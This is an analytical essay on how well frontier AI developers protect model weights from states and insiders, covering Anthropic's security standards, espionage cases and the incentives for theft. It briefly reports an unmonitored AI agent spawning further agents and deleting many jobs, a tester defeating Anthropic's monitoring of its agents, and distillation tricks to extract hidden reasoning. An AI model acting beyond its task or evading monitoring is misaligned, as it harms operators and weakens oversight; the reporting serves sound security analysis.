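Anthropic built ASL-3 around the danger of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which is different from the danger Developer A faces. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain such weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security goal as being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" and says the measures address non-state attackers.

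Leaving out states is reasonable for that danger. A government that wants such weapons can hire its own scientists, so a stolen model would help it less than it would help a small group of amateurs. States matter more for controlled use of a research-capable model, because a state might have the data center and research staff to turn a stolen model into a stronger one, while a criminal gang is unlikely to have them. A state is therefore the thief most likely to end Developer A's 24 months early, and the standard doesn't cover states.

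Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, the same month the standard took effect. The changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out the company's safety commitments, shows that a revision dated May 14 removed sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state from the threats the standard covers.

One argument for the change is that stopping someone who already has legitimate access to the weights is much harder than stopping an intruder. Another is that a modest standard that a company meets is more informative than an ambitious one that it quietly misses. But a standard is supposed to make a company improve its security before it releases a more dangerous model. If the company can revise the standard just as the release is due, outsiders learn what security it already had, but the standard does little to improve it.

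Version 3.0 of the policy, effective February 24, 2026, went further in this direction. Earlier versions combined broad goals with lists of required controls, and Anthropic says it found the lists too rigid. It now publishes a roadmap of planned improvements and a risk report every three to six months, and the policy provides for outside reviews. Recommendations for the whole industry, which refer to SL4, are in a separate section. The public gets more information than before but has fewer fixed requirements to hold Anthropic to. Recommending that every developer reach SL4 also doesn't commit any single developer to reaching it first.

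The public claims about the two companies differ in who made them and what that person could see:

| Date | Developer | Basis of the claim | What it says about weight security |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Self-report on activating ASL-3 | Highly protected against most attackers; aimed at non-state attackers |
| May 14, 2025 | Anthropic | Revision of its own policy | Sophisticated and state-compromised insiders no longer in scope |
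| February 2026 | Anthropic | Self-report, partly redacted | Ten notable controls; targeted state operations and insiders with access to weight systems out of scope |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | Self-report, more heavily redacted | The same ten controls; no frontier developer can stop states and sophisticated insiders |
| December 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Assessments that Anthropic attributes to RAND, without internal access | At or just below SL3 |

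### Other companies' data centers

In February 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.6 directly and through three cloud platforms, Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure. This led to a public dispute about whether the company had met ASL-3. Critics argued that it probably hadn't, because ASL-3 requires protection against corporate spies and some people at the cloud companies have physical access to the machines that hold the weights.

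An Anthropic staff member, giving a personal impression rather than an official position, replied that partner companies' employees with physical access to the machines but no authorized access to the weights are in scope, and that Anthropic is highly protected against them. The staff member added that Anthropic would still treat a theft by an out-of-scope attacker as a security incident.

The two sides agree about what the standard covers but disagree about whether Anthropic's controls would stop someone standing next to the server. The details that could settle this are not public. The critics have some general support in the draft standard for SL5. According to the draft, the commercial security models for AI chips don't cover physical attacks, so protection against them depends largely on a cloud company's guards and vetting. In Anthropic's favor, cloud companies host data for banks and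 governments and would lose a great deal of business if customers thought their staff stole it.

Each additional location that holds a model's weights raises the risk of theft, even if every location is well defended. Suppose Developer A serves its model from its own data center and three cloud platforms, and each of the four has an independent 5 percent chance of having the weights stolen within 24 months. The chance of at least one theft is about 19 percent. If one platform is weaker and its chance is 20 percent, the total rises to about 31 percent, and that platform contributes more risk than the other three locations together. An assessor who examined only Developer A's own data center would estimate the risk at 5 percent in both cases.

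The strictest environment doesn't necessarily hold the most valuable model. Anthropic's versions of Claude for national security work run in Amazon's clouds for secret and top-secret data, where every user needs a security clearance. In February, the most capable of these versions was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the company's best model, Opus 4.6, was on the commercial platforms.

### Reading a company's report about itself

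Some parts of Anthropic's self-report deserve more trust than others. Anthropic had little to gain from announcing that it can't stop a determined state, so that statement is probably true. It is also the part that agrees with the December ratings. Its claim to be well protected against criminals needs more support, because any company would want to say so. Anthropic may well be right that no frontier developer meets the higher bar, but it is an informed outsider who cannot inspect its rivals' systems, and the claim makes its own shortfall look normal.

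In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found the August document moderately reassuring, provided that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst problems. The company had disclosed alarming things that it did not have to disclose, and its mistakes were no worse than Mowshowitz would have expected.

The incidents in the August report are more useful than the list of controls because they show how controls work in practice. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people working for outside vendors used Anthropic's models without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught, so nothing alerted anyone for eleven months. ai.rud.is reports that a later review found no evidence of concerning misuse. The missing record is the worrying part for weight security, because when a monitoring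 system raises no alarm, it may have found nothing or it may not be running.

In another case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Neither the employee's use of AI nor the additional agents that the first one started were monitored. One of these agents deleted many jobs, and staff discovered the problem because the jobs were gone. A thief copying files on the same cluster would not have left that clue, because copying deletes nothing.

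In a third incident, outside contractors obtained a key to several models, including a preview of Mythos that was reachable for roughly two weeks. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. If the contractors had instead copied weights on the first day, shutting off access two weeks later would not have undone the theft.

These cases make it harder to assume that a control works everywhere just because a report lists it. They don't show that anyone could have reached the weights, which are protected by controls that the vendors' systems and ordinary clusters may lack.

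Outsiders have found weaknesses too. In October 2026 a team of friendly hackers got into Slack, Anthropic's staff messaging service, by exploiting flaws in other companies' software. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, calls this the scariest hack of that period and notes that OpenAI also relies heavily on Slack. An intruder is unlikely to find a 2-terabyte file of weights on Slack, but could well find algorithmic secrets or learn which employees can approve access to the weights.

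### What redaction hides

According to its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic removes passages from its public reports if they would directly increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercial information without enough public benefit. Technical employees and some outside reviewers can read the full version, and the company asks reviewers whether the redactions are appropriate.

Redaction makes sense for weight security, since a published list of gaps would help attackers, but it also removes the information a reader needs to grade a company. In the August report, Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls, redacted the caveats, and did not indicate which six controls they apply to. If every combination is equally likely, there is only a 13 percent chance that the two controls on moving the weights file (the cap on outgoing data and the storage restriction) are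 both free of caveats. Each caveat might be a trivial exception for one office, or it might exempt an entire cloud platform from the control.

The best remedy is an outsider who can see the redacted material, attack the system and publish a judgment. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and developers' safeguards, did something close to this for a different safeguard in February and March 2026. The tester spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic had fixed by August. A similar test of the weights' protection would be better evidence of Anthropic's true level than its list of controls or a grade from outside.

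### Developers without a public grade

The ratings in the *Financial Times* story cover only OpenAI and Anthropic, so they are not evidence that Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI or any Chinese developer would rate well. Anthropic has attracted much of the criticism partly because it has published so much that critics can examine.

The public evidence on OpenAI's security consists of RAND's reported grade and Rosen's judgment. OpenAI's position is less certain than Anthropic's, because Anthropic's own reports also rule out protection against states. OpenAI could be somewhat better or worse than SL3, but if it were well above that level, it would have had good reason to say so once the story appeared.

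Google's position overlaps with Anthropic's because Google's cloud serves Claude. A weakness in that cloud could expose Anthropic's weights, and perhaps Google's own if they run on the same infrastructure. Google has an advantage over Anthropic because it can keep its weights in data centers it controls.

Security levels mean less for developers that publish their weights. Moonshot has no need to guard Kimi K3, since anyone can download it, but the company's security still matters for its unreleased models and algorithmic secrets. If a Chinese developer decided to keep a research-capable model private, it would face the same problem as Developer A, with American intelligence agencies among the likely attackers.

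## What past espionage and breaches show

No theft of frontier weights has been publicly confirmed, so nobody can check these grades against one. The closest evidence comes from thefts of other guarded technology and from break-ins at AI companies and their suppliers. The entries below for the OpenAI recorder and Nvidia rest on allegations that no court has tested.

| Case | What the intruder got | Access | Time unnoticed | How it came to light | State link |
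|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1940s | Atomic bomb designs and production methods | Scientists and other staff | Years | Decrypted Soviet cables | Certain |
| NXP, 2017 to 2020 | Chip designs | Staff passwords | More than two years | A breach at an airline | Researchers tied the hackers to China |
| Google, 2022 to 2023 | Trade secrets about AI supercomputers | Employee | 19 months | A tip from outside | Alleged, but a judge found it unproved |
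| OpenAI's staff messages, 2023 | Details of AI designs | Outside hacker | Not public | A newspaper report | OpenAI believed there was none |
| Email hosted by Microsoft, 2023 | US officials' email | Logins forged with a stolen key | About a month | A customer's alert | China |
| Microsoft's own email, 2023 to 2024 | Executives' email, then source code | Guessed password | About seven weeks | Microsoft's security team | Russia |
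| Anthropic API key, April 2026 | Use of models, but no weights | Outside contractors | About two weeks | Not public | None shown |
| OpenAI recorder, September 2026 | Not public | Employee | About two days | OpenAI staff found it | None shown |
| Nvidia, 2026 | Not public | Relationship with the chief executive | Not public | American surveillance | US officials' conclusion, according to the press |

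### Linwei Ding at Google

The trial of Linwei Ding produced the fullest public account of a theft from an AI company. Ding, a software engineer at Google, worked on the systems that join thousands of the company's AI chips into one supercomputer, so he had a legitimate reason to read the documents he took. According to The Wire China, a business magazine, he copied text and screenshots from Google's internal network into the notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal account. He uploaded 129 files on the first day, in May 2022. By December 2023 he had uploaded more than 14,000 pages, and prosecutors said about 2,400 of them contained trade secrets.

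Google's software logged the uploads, along with about six million other uploads and downloads a day. Pasting the text into notes had removed the author names and folder locations that the software relied on to flag confidential documents. In early December 2023 security staff noticed 66 of the files, but they suspected Ding of planning to leave and poach colleagues. An investigator questioned him by video, had him sign a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and closed the case. Ding took the call in China, where he was raising money for his own startup. He had asked an intern in California to swipe his badge so he would seem to be at the office.

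Three weeks later, someone outside Google told the company about a presentation Ding had given to investors in Beijing. Ding had already returned to California and booked a one-way flight back to Beijing for January 7. FBI agents broke down his door on January 6. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* says Google detected the theft, but the trial testimony suggests that Google mostly used its logs to confirm the tip.

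In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Some evidence suggested a link to the Chinese state. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* cites his application to a government-sponsored talent plan in Shanghai, in which he offered to help China reach an international level of computing infrastructure. But Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August. According to Courthouse News, Ding had dealt with Chinese state bodies in November 2023, but the judge called it "too great a leap" to conclude from this that he had meant to benefit them the previous spring. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the ruling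 described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

The theft still went on for a year and a half at Google, one of the world's richest technology companies. Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. That sentence may not deter the next insider. Ding is appealing. The State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

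The court had to decide what Ding intended. The trial left unclear whether a state could have ended up with the files, which anyone estimating the risk of theft needs to know. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent them to anyone, and his lawyer told the jury that he "never used them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). But he had discussed investment with a state-owned company and listed others as prospective customers. A government that pays engineers to come home with their expertise doesn't have to recruit them as spies. An estimate that counts only recruited agents would therefore miss people like Ding, who steal for their own careers but may still bring the technology to a state.

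### The recorder at OpenAI

The OpenAI case covers a much shorter period and has far less public evidence. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found an audio recorder on September 30, 2026, in a room where executives often discussed confidential research and strategy. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan of installing it. He was an engineer who had joined the company in July 2025 and had no authority to use the room.

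The room had no camera at the time. The FBI says OpenAI then added one, which filmed Alfozan checking behind the television where the recorder had been. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) also reports that footage from elsewhere in the office showed him near the room on nearly a dozen occasions the previous month. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the complaint also alleges that security staff found a second, similar recorder in a bag with his identification, and that someone used a chatbot account linked to his spouse to ask how to build a continuous recorder and encrypt its memory card.

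Nobody has said publicly what the first recorder captured, and its contents were encrypted. OpenAI says it has no sign that Alfozan improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting conversations, but the complaint doesn't explain why he wanted the recordings. According to Gioino (2026), in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*, the FBI says he and his family had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia. The tickets would fit either an escape or a family moving home. Bhutia (2026), in *Espionage Comes For AI*, describes his professional ties to Saudi organizations and notes that none proves he was working for a government.

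If the allegations are true, OpenAI caught this much faster than Google caught Ding. But an engineer who is allowed into the meeting and remembers what people say would be harder to catch than someone who hides a recorder behind a television, because there is no device to find.

### Break-ins from outside

The most relevant earlier break-in at OpenAI became public only because the *New York Times* reported it in July 2024. According to the newspaper, a hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer information and they believed the person had no ties to a foreign government. They may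 have been right, but outsiders could not check for another 15 months.

In 2023 hackers whom American officials linked to China used a stolen Microsoft cryptographic key to forge logins and read the email of senior US officials. The State Department noticed first, because it had set up its own alert for unusual access to mailboxes. The following year the US Cyber Safety Review Board reported that Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had got the key. The theft of the key is a closer parallel to weight theft than the theft of the emails, because the hackers copied a small, closely guarded file and Microsoft found out only after they used it. If a state ran stolen weights in its own data center, the owner might never see them being used.

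The second intrusion, at Microsoft, began in November 2023. The company had excellent security staff, but hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service tried common passwords on many accounts until they got into an old test account that lacked multifactor authentication. From there they reached the email of Microsoft's senior leaders and security staff, and later some of its source code. Microsoft's own team discovered them after about seven weeks. Neither intrusion is known to have reached any model weights.

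As far as anyone has shown, the contractors who obtained a key to Anthropic's models in April 2026 worked for neither Anthropic nor a foreign spy agency. Counting only a developer's own employees as insiders would leave out these contractors.

### Nvidia, false applicants and the response

A spy may also get close to one powerful person instead of getting a job. In October 2026 the *New York Times* reported that American officials had concluded that Alice Huang, an executive at a Singapore data center company, was a Chinese intelligence asset. The officials were already examining whether she had steered Nvidia's AI chips to China when surveillance revealed her close relationship with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, according to Political Wire's *Nvidia Chief Is Seen as Target of Chinese Spy Plot* (2026), which quotes the newspaper.

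Jensen Huang resigned on November 12. Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026) notes that the agency could not independently confirm the reports and that details of the relationship were unclear. Alice Huang's former employer, Megaspeed, says she left in August 2025 and has opened an internal inquiry, according to ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026). Nobody has shown publicly that Nvidia's chief executive passed on any secrets. If the officials are right about her, however, Chinese intelligence had a contact close to the head of the company that supplies most of the world's AI chips, and vetting Nvidia's engineers would not have prevented it.

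AI companies also report people trying to get in through ordinary hiring. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it has been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expects this to continue. It also warned that state-backed groups or competitors could pressure employees, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. Johnson (2026) reports in *All the security risks Anthropic is worried about before its IPO* that the company also expects more attempts by foreign governments to access its best models, and that it admits in the filing to having gone ahead with projects despite "known limitations or gaps in our defenses".

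Companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk in such a filing, so the warnings about the future are weak evidence. The statement that false applicants have already targeted the company is stronger evidence because it describes something that happened, but it omits how many there were, whether any got a job, and who sent them. Some may have wanted only a salary, since North Korea has placed remote workers with false identities at hundreds of American companies, largely to earn money.

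OpenAI and Anthropic are both hiring people with experience in intelligence work. Constantin, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". An FBI veteran of nearly 24 years has run its corporate security since August 2025. Anthropic has hired from American intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff, and its national security advisory council includes a former deputy director of the CIA.

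These hires suggest that the companies take the threat seriously, but they don't show how many spies there are or how many the new staff will catch. OpenAI's head of security had been in the job for about a year when the recorder appeared in an executive room that had no camera.

### Two older thefts

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, is the standard example of a state stealing a closely guarded secret. The US Army put the main laboratory at Los Alamos, on an isolated plateau in New Mexico, censored the mail and told most workers only what they needed to know. Soviet intelligence still got the design of the plutonium bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist, had been passing secrets since 1941. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American bomb in 1949, and Fuchs confessed in 1950, after American codebreakers had read Soviet cables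 that pointed to him.

Others took longer to come to light. The FBI identified the physicist Theodore Hall as a spy in 1950, but prosecutors never charged him, partly because a trial could have exposed the codebreaking. The public learned about him in the 1990s. George Koval, who worked at production sites in Tennessee and Ohio, became publicly known as a spy in 2007, when Russia gave him a posthumous honor. Historians did not name a fourth spy at Los Alamos, Oscar Seborer, until 2019. The Soviet and American governments each had reasons to keep these thefts quiet and did so.

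The historian David Holloway estimated that without stolen information about the American atomic bomb, the Soviet Union would have built its own by 1951 or 1952 instead of 1949. By that estimate, the theft saved two or three years, but Soviet scientists still had to produce the plutonium and build the bomb.

NXP, a Dutch company that makes chips for cars and bank cards, had intruders on its network from late 2017 to early 2020. The newspaper *NRC* reported in 2023 that a hacking group called Chimera, which security researchers have tied to China, had used employees' login details to get in and returned regularly to look for new chip designs. The intrusion was discovered after the same group broke into the Dutch airline Transavia, whose investigators noticed traffic to and from NXP's home city. NXP played down the damage, saying its designs were too complex to copy easily.

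An expert for the defense similarly told the jury that nobody could plausibly rebuild Google's system from the documents Ding took. This argument is much weaker for weights than for blueprints, because blueprints are of limited use without engineers and factories, while a weights file already contains the result of the training. A state may therefore gain more from stealing a model than past thefts suggest.

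### The chance of at least one compromised insider

None of these cases shows what share of people with access are compromised, meaning that they are leaking to an outside power willingly or under pressure. If that share is *p*, and each of *n* people is compromised independently of the others, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 0.5 percent and 200 people have access, the chance that none is compromised is 0.995<sup>200</sup>, or about 37 percent, so the chance that at least one is compromised is about 63 percent.

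| Share compromised | 20 people | 200 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 1% | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |

Dean assumed the 0.5 percent figure, describing it as roughly consistent with the number of spies among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project. His scenario raises it to 1 percent in 2026 as governments pay more attention to AI. Five spies roughly matches the best-known cases, but the rate depends heavily on counting only a thousand people. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Five spies among all of them would be 0.004 percent, and at that rate, a group of 1,000 people would have only a 4 percent chance of containing a spy.

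The smaller denominator is better because Soviet intelligence had little use for a spy among the construction workers. But a rate based on about five people is very uncertain. It counts only identified spies, so the true rate may be higher. On the other hand, several of those spies were communists who volunteered to help a wartime ally, while a Chinese or Russian recruiter in San Francisco today has to rely more on money, threats, patriotism or family ties.

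Independence is a strong assumption as well. Julius Rosenberg recruited his brother-in-law David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, so one person's recruitment made another's more likely. If compromised people always came in groups of five, at the same average rate, 200 employees would amount to 40 independent chances instead of 200. The chance of at least one compromised person would then fall from 63 to 18 percent.

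Uncertainty about the rate has a similar effect. Suppose there are even odds that either nobody at a company is compromised or 1 percent of the staff are. The average rate is still 0.5 percent, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 employees is compromised drops from 99 percent to about 50 percent. The 99 percent figure is therefore right only if the rate is very unlikely to be close to zero, and the evidence doesn't justify that much confidence.

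Bhutia reports that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said on a podcast that he was "90 percent" certain that China has spies inside Anthropic and OpenAI. At Dean's assumed rate of 0.5 percent, a company with about 460 people would have a 90 percent chance of having at least one spy. Coxon's estimate is consistent with that rate, but it is one person's judgment and doesn't confirm it.

A compromised employee can't necessarily steal a model. Dean's rate covers people who know a company's most useful secrets, many of whom can't copy its weights. If Developer A gives 200 people some access but requires a second person to approve each request, a thief needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. The chance that at least two of the 200 are compromised is 26 percent, and those two would also have to find each other or have the same handler. An approver picked at random would have a one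 in 200 chance of being compromised. The main weakness of joint approval is probably an honest colleague who approves a request without looking closely, much as Google's investigator closed Ding's case after a video call.

### What the record can support

The cases are good evidence that states can get people or software inside well-defended organizations, and that the victims may take months or years to notice. Researchers can't use them to calculate a rate of theft, because the number of operations that failed and the number that succeeded undetected aren't public.

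These cases are also a biased sample, because each became public only after somebody found and disclosed it. Clumsy thieves are therefore probably overrepresented. Ding, for example, gave a public presentation about technology he had stolen, which few intelligence officers would do.

Most known cases involved documents, conversations or emails. The breaches at Fireworks AI, where criminals seem to have accessed some customers' unfinished models, come closest to an exception. People who steal documents can take a few pages at a time and still get something useful, but a working model requires essentially all of a very large file. Past cases are therefore better evidence of how often states gain access than of how often they could steal a model.

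The lack of any confirmed weight theft should only slightly lower an estimate of the chance that one has happened. Suppose someone starts with a 20 percent chance that a state has already stolen a frontier model, and a 25 percent chance that such a theft would be public by now. Hearing nothing should lower the first estimate to about 16 percent. If the chance of a theft becoming public were 90 percent, the estimate would fall to about 2 percent, but the history of the Manhattan Project makes so high a chance hard to believe.

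Finding a theft late also affects what the developer can do about it. If someone copied Developer A's weights in month 3 and the company took as long to notice as Google did with Ding, it would find out in month 22. Until then it would keep planning its research as though it had the only copy.

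## Why a state's reward for stealing grows as AI automates research

By one historian's estimate, stolen designs brought the first Soviet atomic bomb forward by two or three years. A government that is thinking about stealing model weights has to guess at that kind of saving in advance and compare it with the price. Roughly, it has a motive to try if

*p* × (*V* − *S*) > *C* + *q* × *D*

Here *p* is the chance that the operation succeeds, *V* is what the weights are worth to the state, and *S* is what it could get from the best substitute. On the other side, *C* is the cost of the operation, *q* is the chance that the victim finds out and blames the state, and *D* is the damage that would follow.

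RAND's budgets put a rough ceiling on *C* of $10 million for a standard state operation and $1 billion for a top-priority one. The other terms are much harder to estimate.

### What the weights are worth

The training run is the easiest part of *V* to price. If Developer A spent $500 million training its model and a state has a 20 percent chance of stealing it, the state's expected saving is $100 million. That is ten times the largest standard budget but a tenth of the largest top-priority budget. If training costs were all that mattered, a leading state would have good reason to try a standard operation, but not its largest top-priority one.

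As AI automates research, saving time becomes worth more to a state. Suppose its companies and agencies spend $30 billion a year on frontier AI, and the stolen weights would move them forward by six months. At that rate of spending, six months of progress is worth $15 billion, and a 20 percent chance of gaining it is worth $3 billion, enough to cover even a top-priority operation. A government that expects AI to determine who wins wars would probably put the value higher.

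A stolen model is also valuable to a state for purposes other than research. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns that foreign labs can feed copied capabilities into military, intelligence and surveillance systems. In a statement on open-weight models, Anthropic argues that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret for China's military and security services. Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs it warns about, but it is surely right that a security service would have uses for a model that never refuses.

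A research-capable model is also valuable because the thief can use it to develop the next model. Copies of it can design experiments, write code and analyze results for as long as it is better than any other model the thief has. Stealing GPT-4 would have saved the thief one training run, while a stolen research model could speed up every project the thief starts afterwards. The cost of stealing it need not be any higher.

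### How much research AI already does

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from about 1 percent early in the year. AI collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work measured, but Claude did none of it fully autonomously, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, so the steep rise is more informative than the exact percentage.

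Claude leads 26 percent of the work. If it finished that share instantly and everyone else carried on at the old pace, the same research would take 74 percent as long, a speed-up of 1.35 times. The true speed-up could be lower, because Claude's share takes time and people have to check it, or higher, because Claude helps with most of the rest.

The share of code that AI writes is an even worse guide. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the company's new code at more than 80 percent in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. AI writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, yet in October 2026 the lab reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The lab's position may be shifting, though. In late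 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its senior leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

METR produced the best outside evidence on speed. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other labs are included.

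These figures allow a rough estimate of what a thief might gain. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra pace in every case, it adds the following amount of progress in a year, measured in months at the old pace:

| Reading of the evidence | Pace compared with before | Progress added by AI in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.1 times | 1 month |
| Including other labs' models | 1.4 times | 4 months |
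| Central estimate | 2 times | 10 months |
| Highest | 2.9 times | 18 months |

A thief would gain this much only if it had Anthropic's chips, staff and methods, and no AI help already. If a state's own models already let it work at 1.4 times its pace without AI, and a stolen model raised that to 1.8, the theft would add about five months of progress in a year instead of ten.

For a state considering theft, the trend in how much AI speeds up research matters more than the current level. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold of "dramatic acceleration", which the company reaches when AI plausibly doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic says in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's findings that it already has. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.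 METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious, agreeing with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low but finding it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These documents are public, so any foreign government can see that the models are becoming more valuable to steal.

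### What a state can get without taking weights

A state can use AI in its research without stealing weights, and some of the alternatives are legal and nearly free. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks, and downloading one carries no diplomatic risk. A government that wants a good general assistant therefore has little reason to steal one. Banerjee similarly argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that buyers should pay less for a stolen model the closer open models are to the frontier.

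Hiring is slower than stealing the weights but brings expertise that the file lacks. An experienced engineer can explain which training methods failed, fix a broken run and help design the next model. China already recruits engineers through talent plans like the one Linwei Ding applied to. But one engineer rarely knows the whole training recipe and can't reproduce 2 trillion weights from memory.

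Algorithmic secrets may be the strongest alternative to weights as a target. Banerjee argues that weights reveal little about how to build a model beyond its architecture. But if the company trained the model on its internal documents, a thief might be able to get the secrets by questioning the model. Anthropic clearly thinks such information is valuable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the confidential details could help its competitors move faster.

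A state could steal both a company's secrets and its model weights. With both, it could continue roughly where the developer left off, so a state that already has the secrets may want the weights more.

### The distillation campaigns

Distillation is the substitute with the most public evidence. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of running distillation campaigns on an industrial scale. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies say the companies have used billions of tokens across millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. CyberScoop and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* give these details of the allegations:

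| Company | Period | Allegation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Since late 2024 | Used 12 American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, to generate training data |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Distilled 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5, for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Distilled Claude and GPT-5 to improve its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | – | Extracted written reasoning and training data, and tried to manipulate Anthropic's coding tool |
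| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Copied reasoning and coding abilities |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus |

The agencies say the companies spread requests over many accounts, cloud providers and resellers, and switched automatically to another route when a developer blocked one. Some companies asked a model to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had just given, to recover reasoning the developer hides.

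Distillation is cheap compared with an intelligence operation. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens cost $200,000, a fiftieth of the largest standard budget. The copier still has to pay for training, and the advisory argues that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out what it spent on distilled data. But Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quotes an April memo in which Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. A copied model also tends to lose the original's safeguards, as Chris Meserole, head of the industry-supported Frontier Model Forum, told Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), and a military customer might consider that an advantage.

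China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral technique, said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. The Foreign Ministry dismissed the claims as smears, according to *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026). None of the six companies commented publicly in response to The Next Web's reports of the allegations.

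The Commerce Ministry defended distillation at least as much as it denied it, so the two governments may disagree more about whether the companies' conduct was wrong than about what they did. The advisory is weaker evidence about the Chinese state, because it says only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", not that Beijing ordered them. It shows strong demand for American capabilities, but it doesn't show that anyone is trying to steal weights, and companies that can meet much of that demand through distillation have less need to steal them.

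### Models that outsiders can't query

Distillation works only on a model the copier can query, and developers now keep some of their best models for internal use. Anthropic's August risk report described one such model, called Model 2. According to Axios, staff use it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release.

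Mowshowitz puts Model 2's lead on Anthropic's broad capability index at only about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8 percent, against 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. A foreign lab that compared only public models would therefore underestimate what Anthropic's own researchers were using, especially its ability to do research, which a thief trying to automate research would want most.

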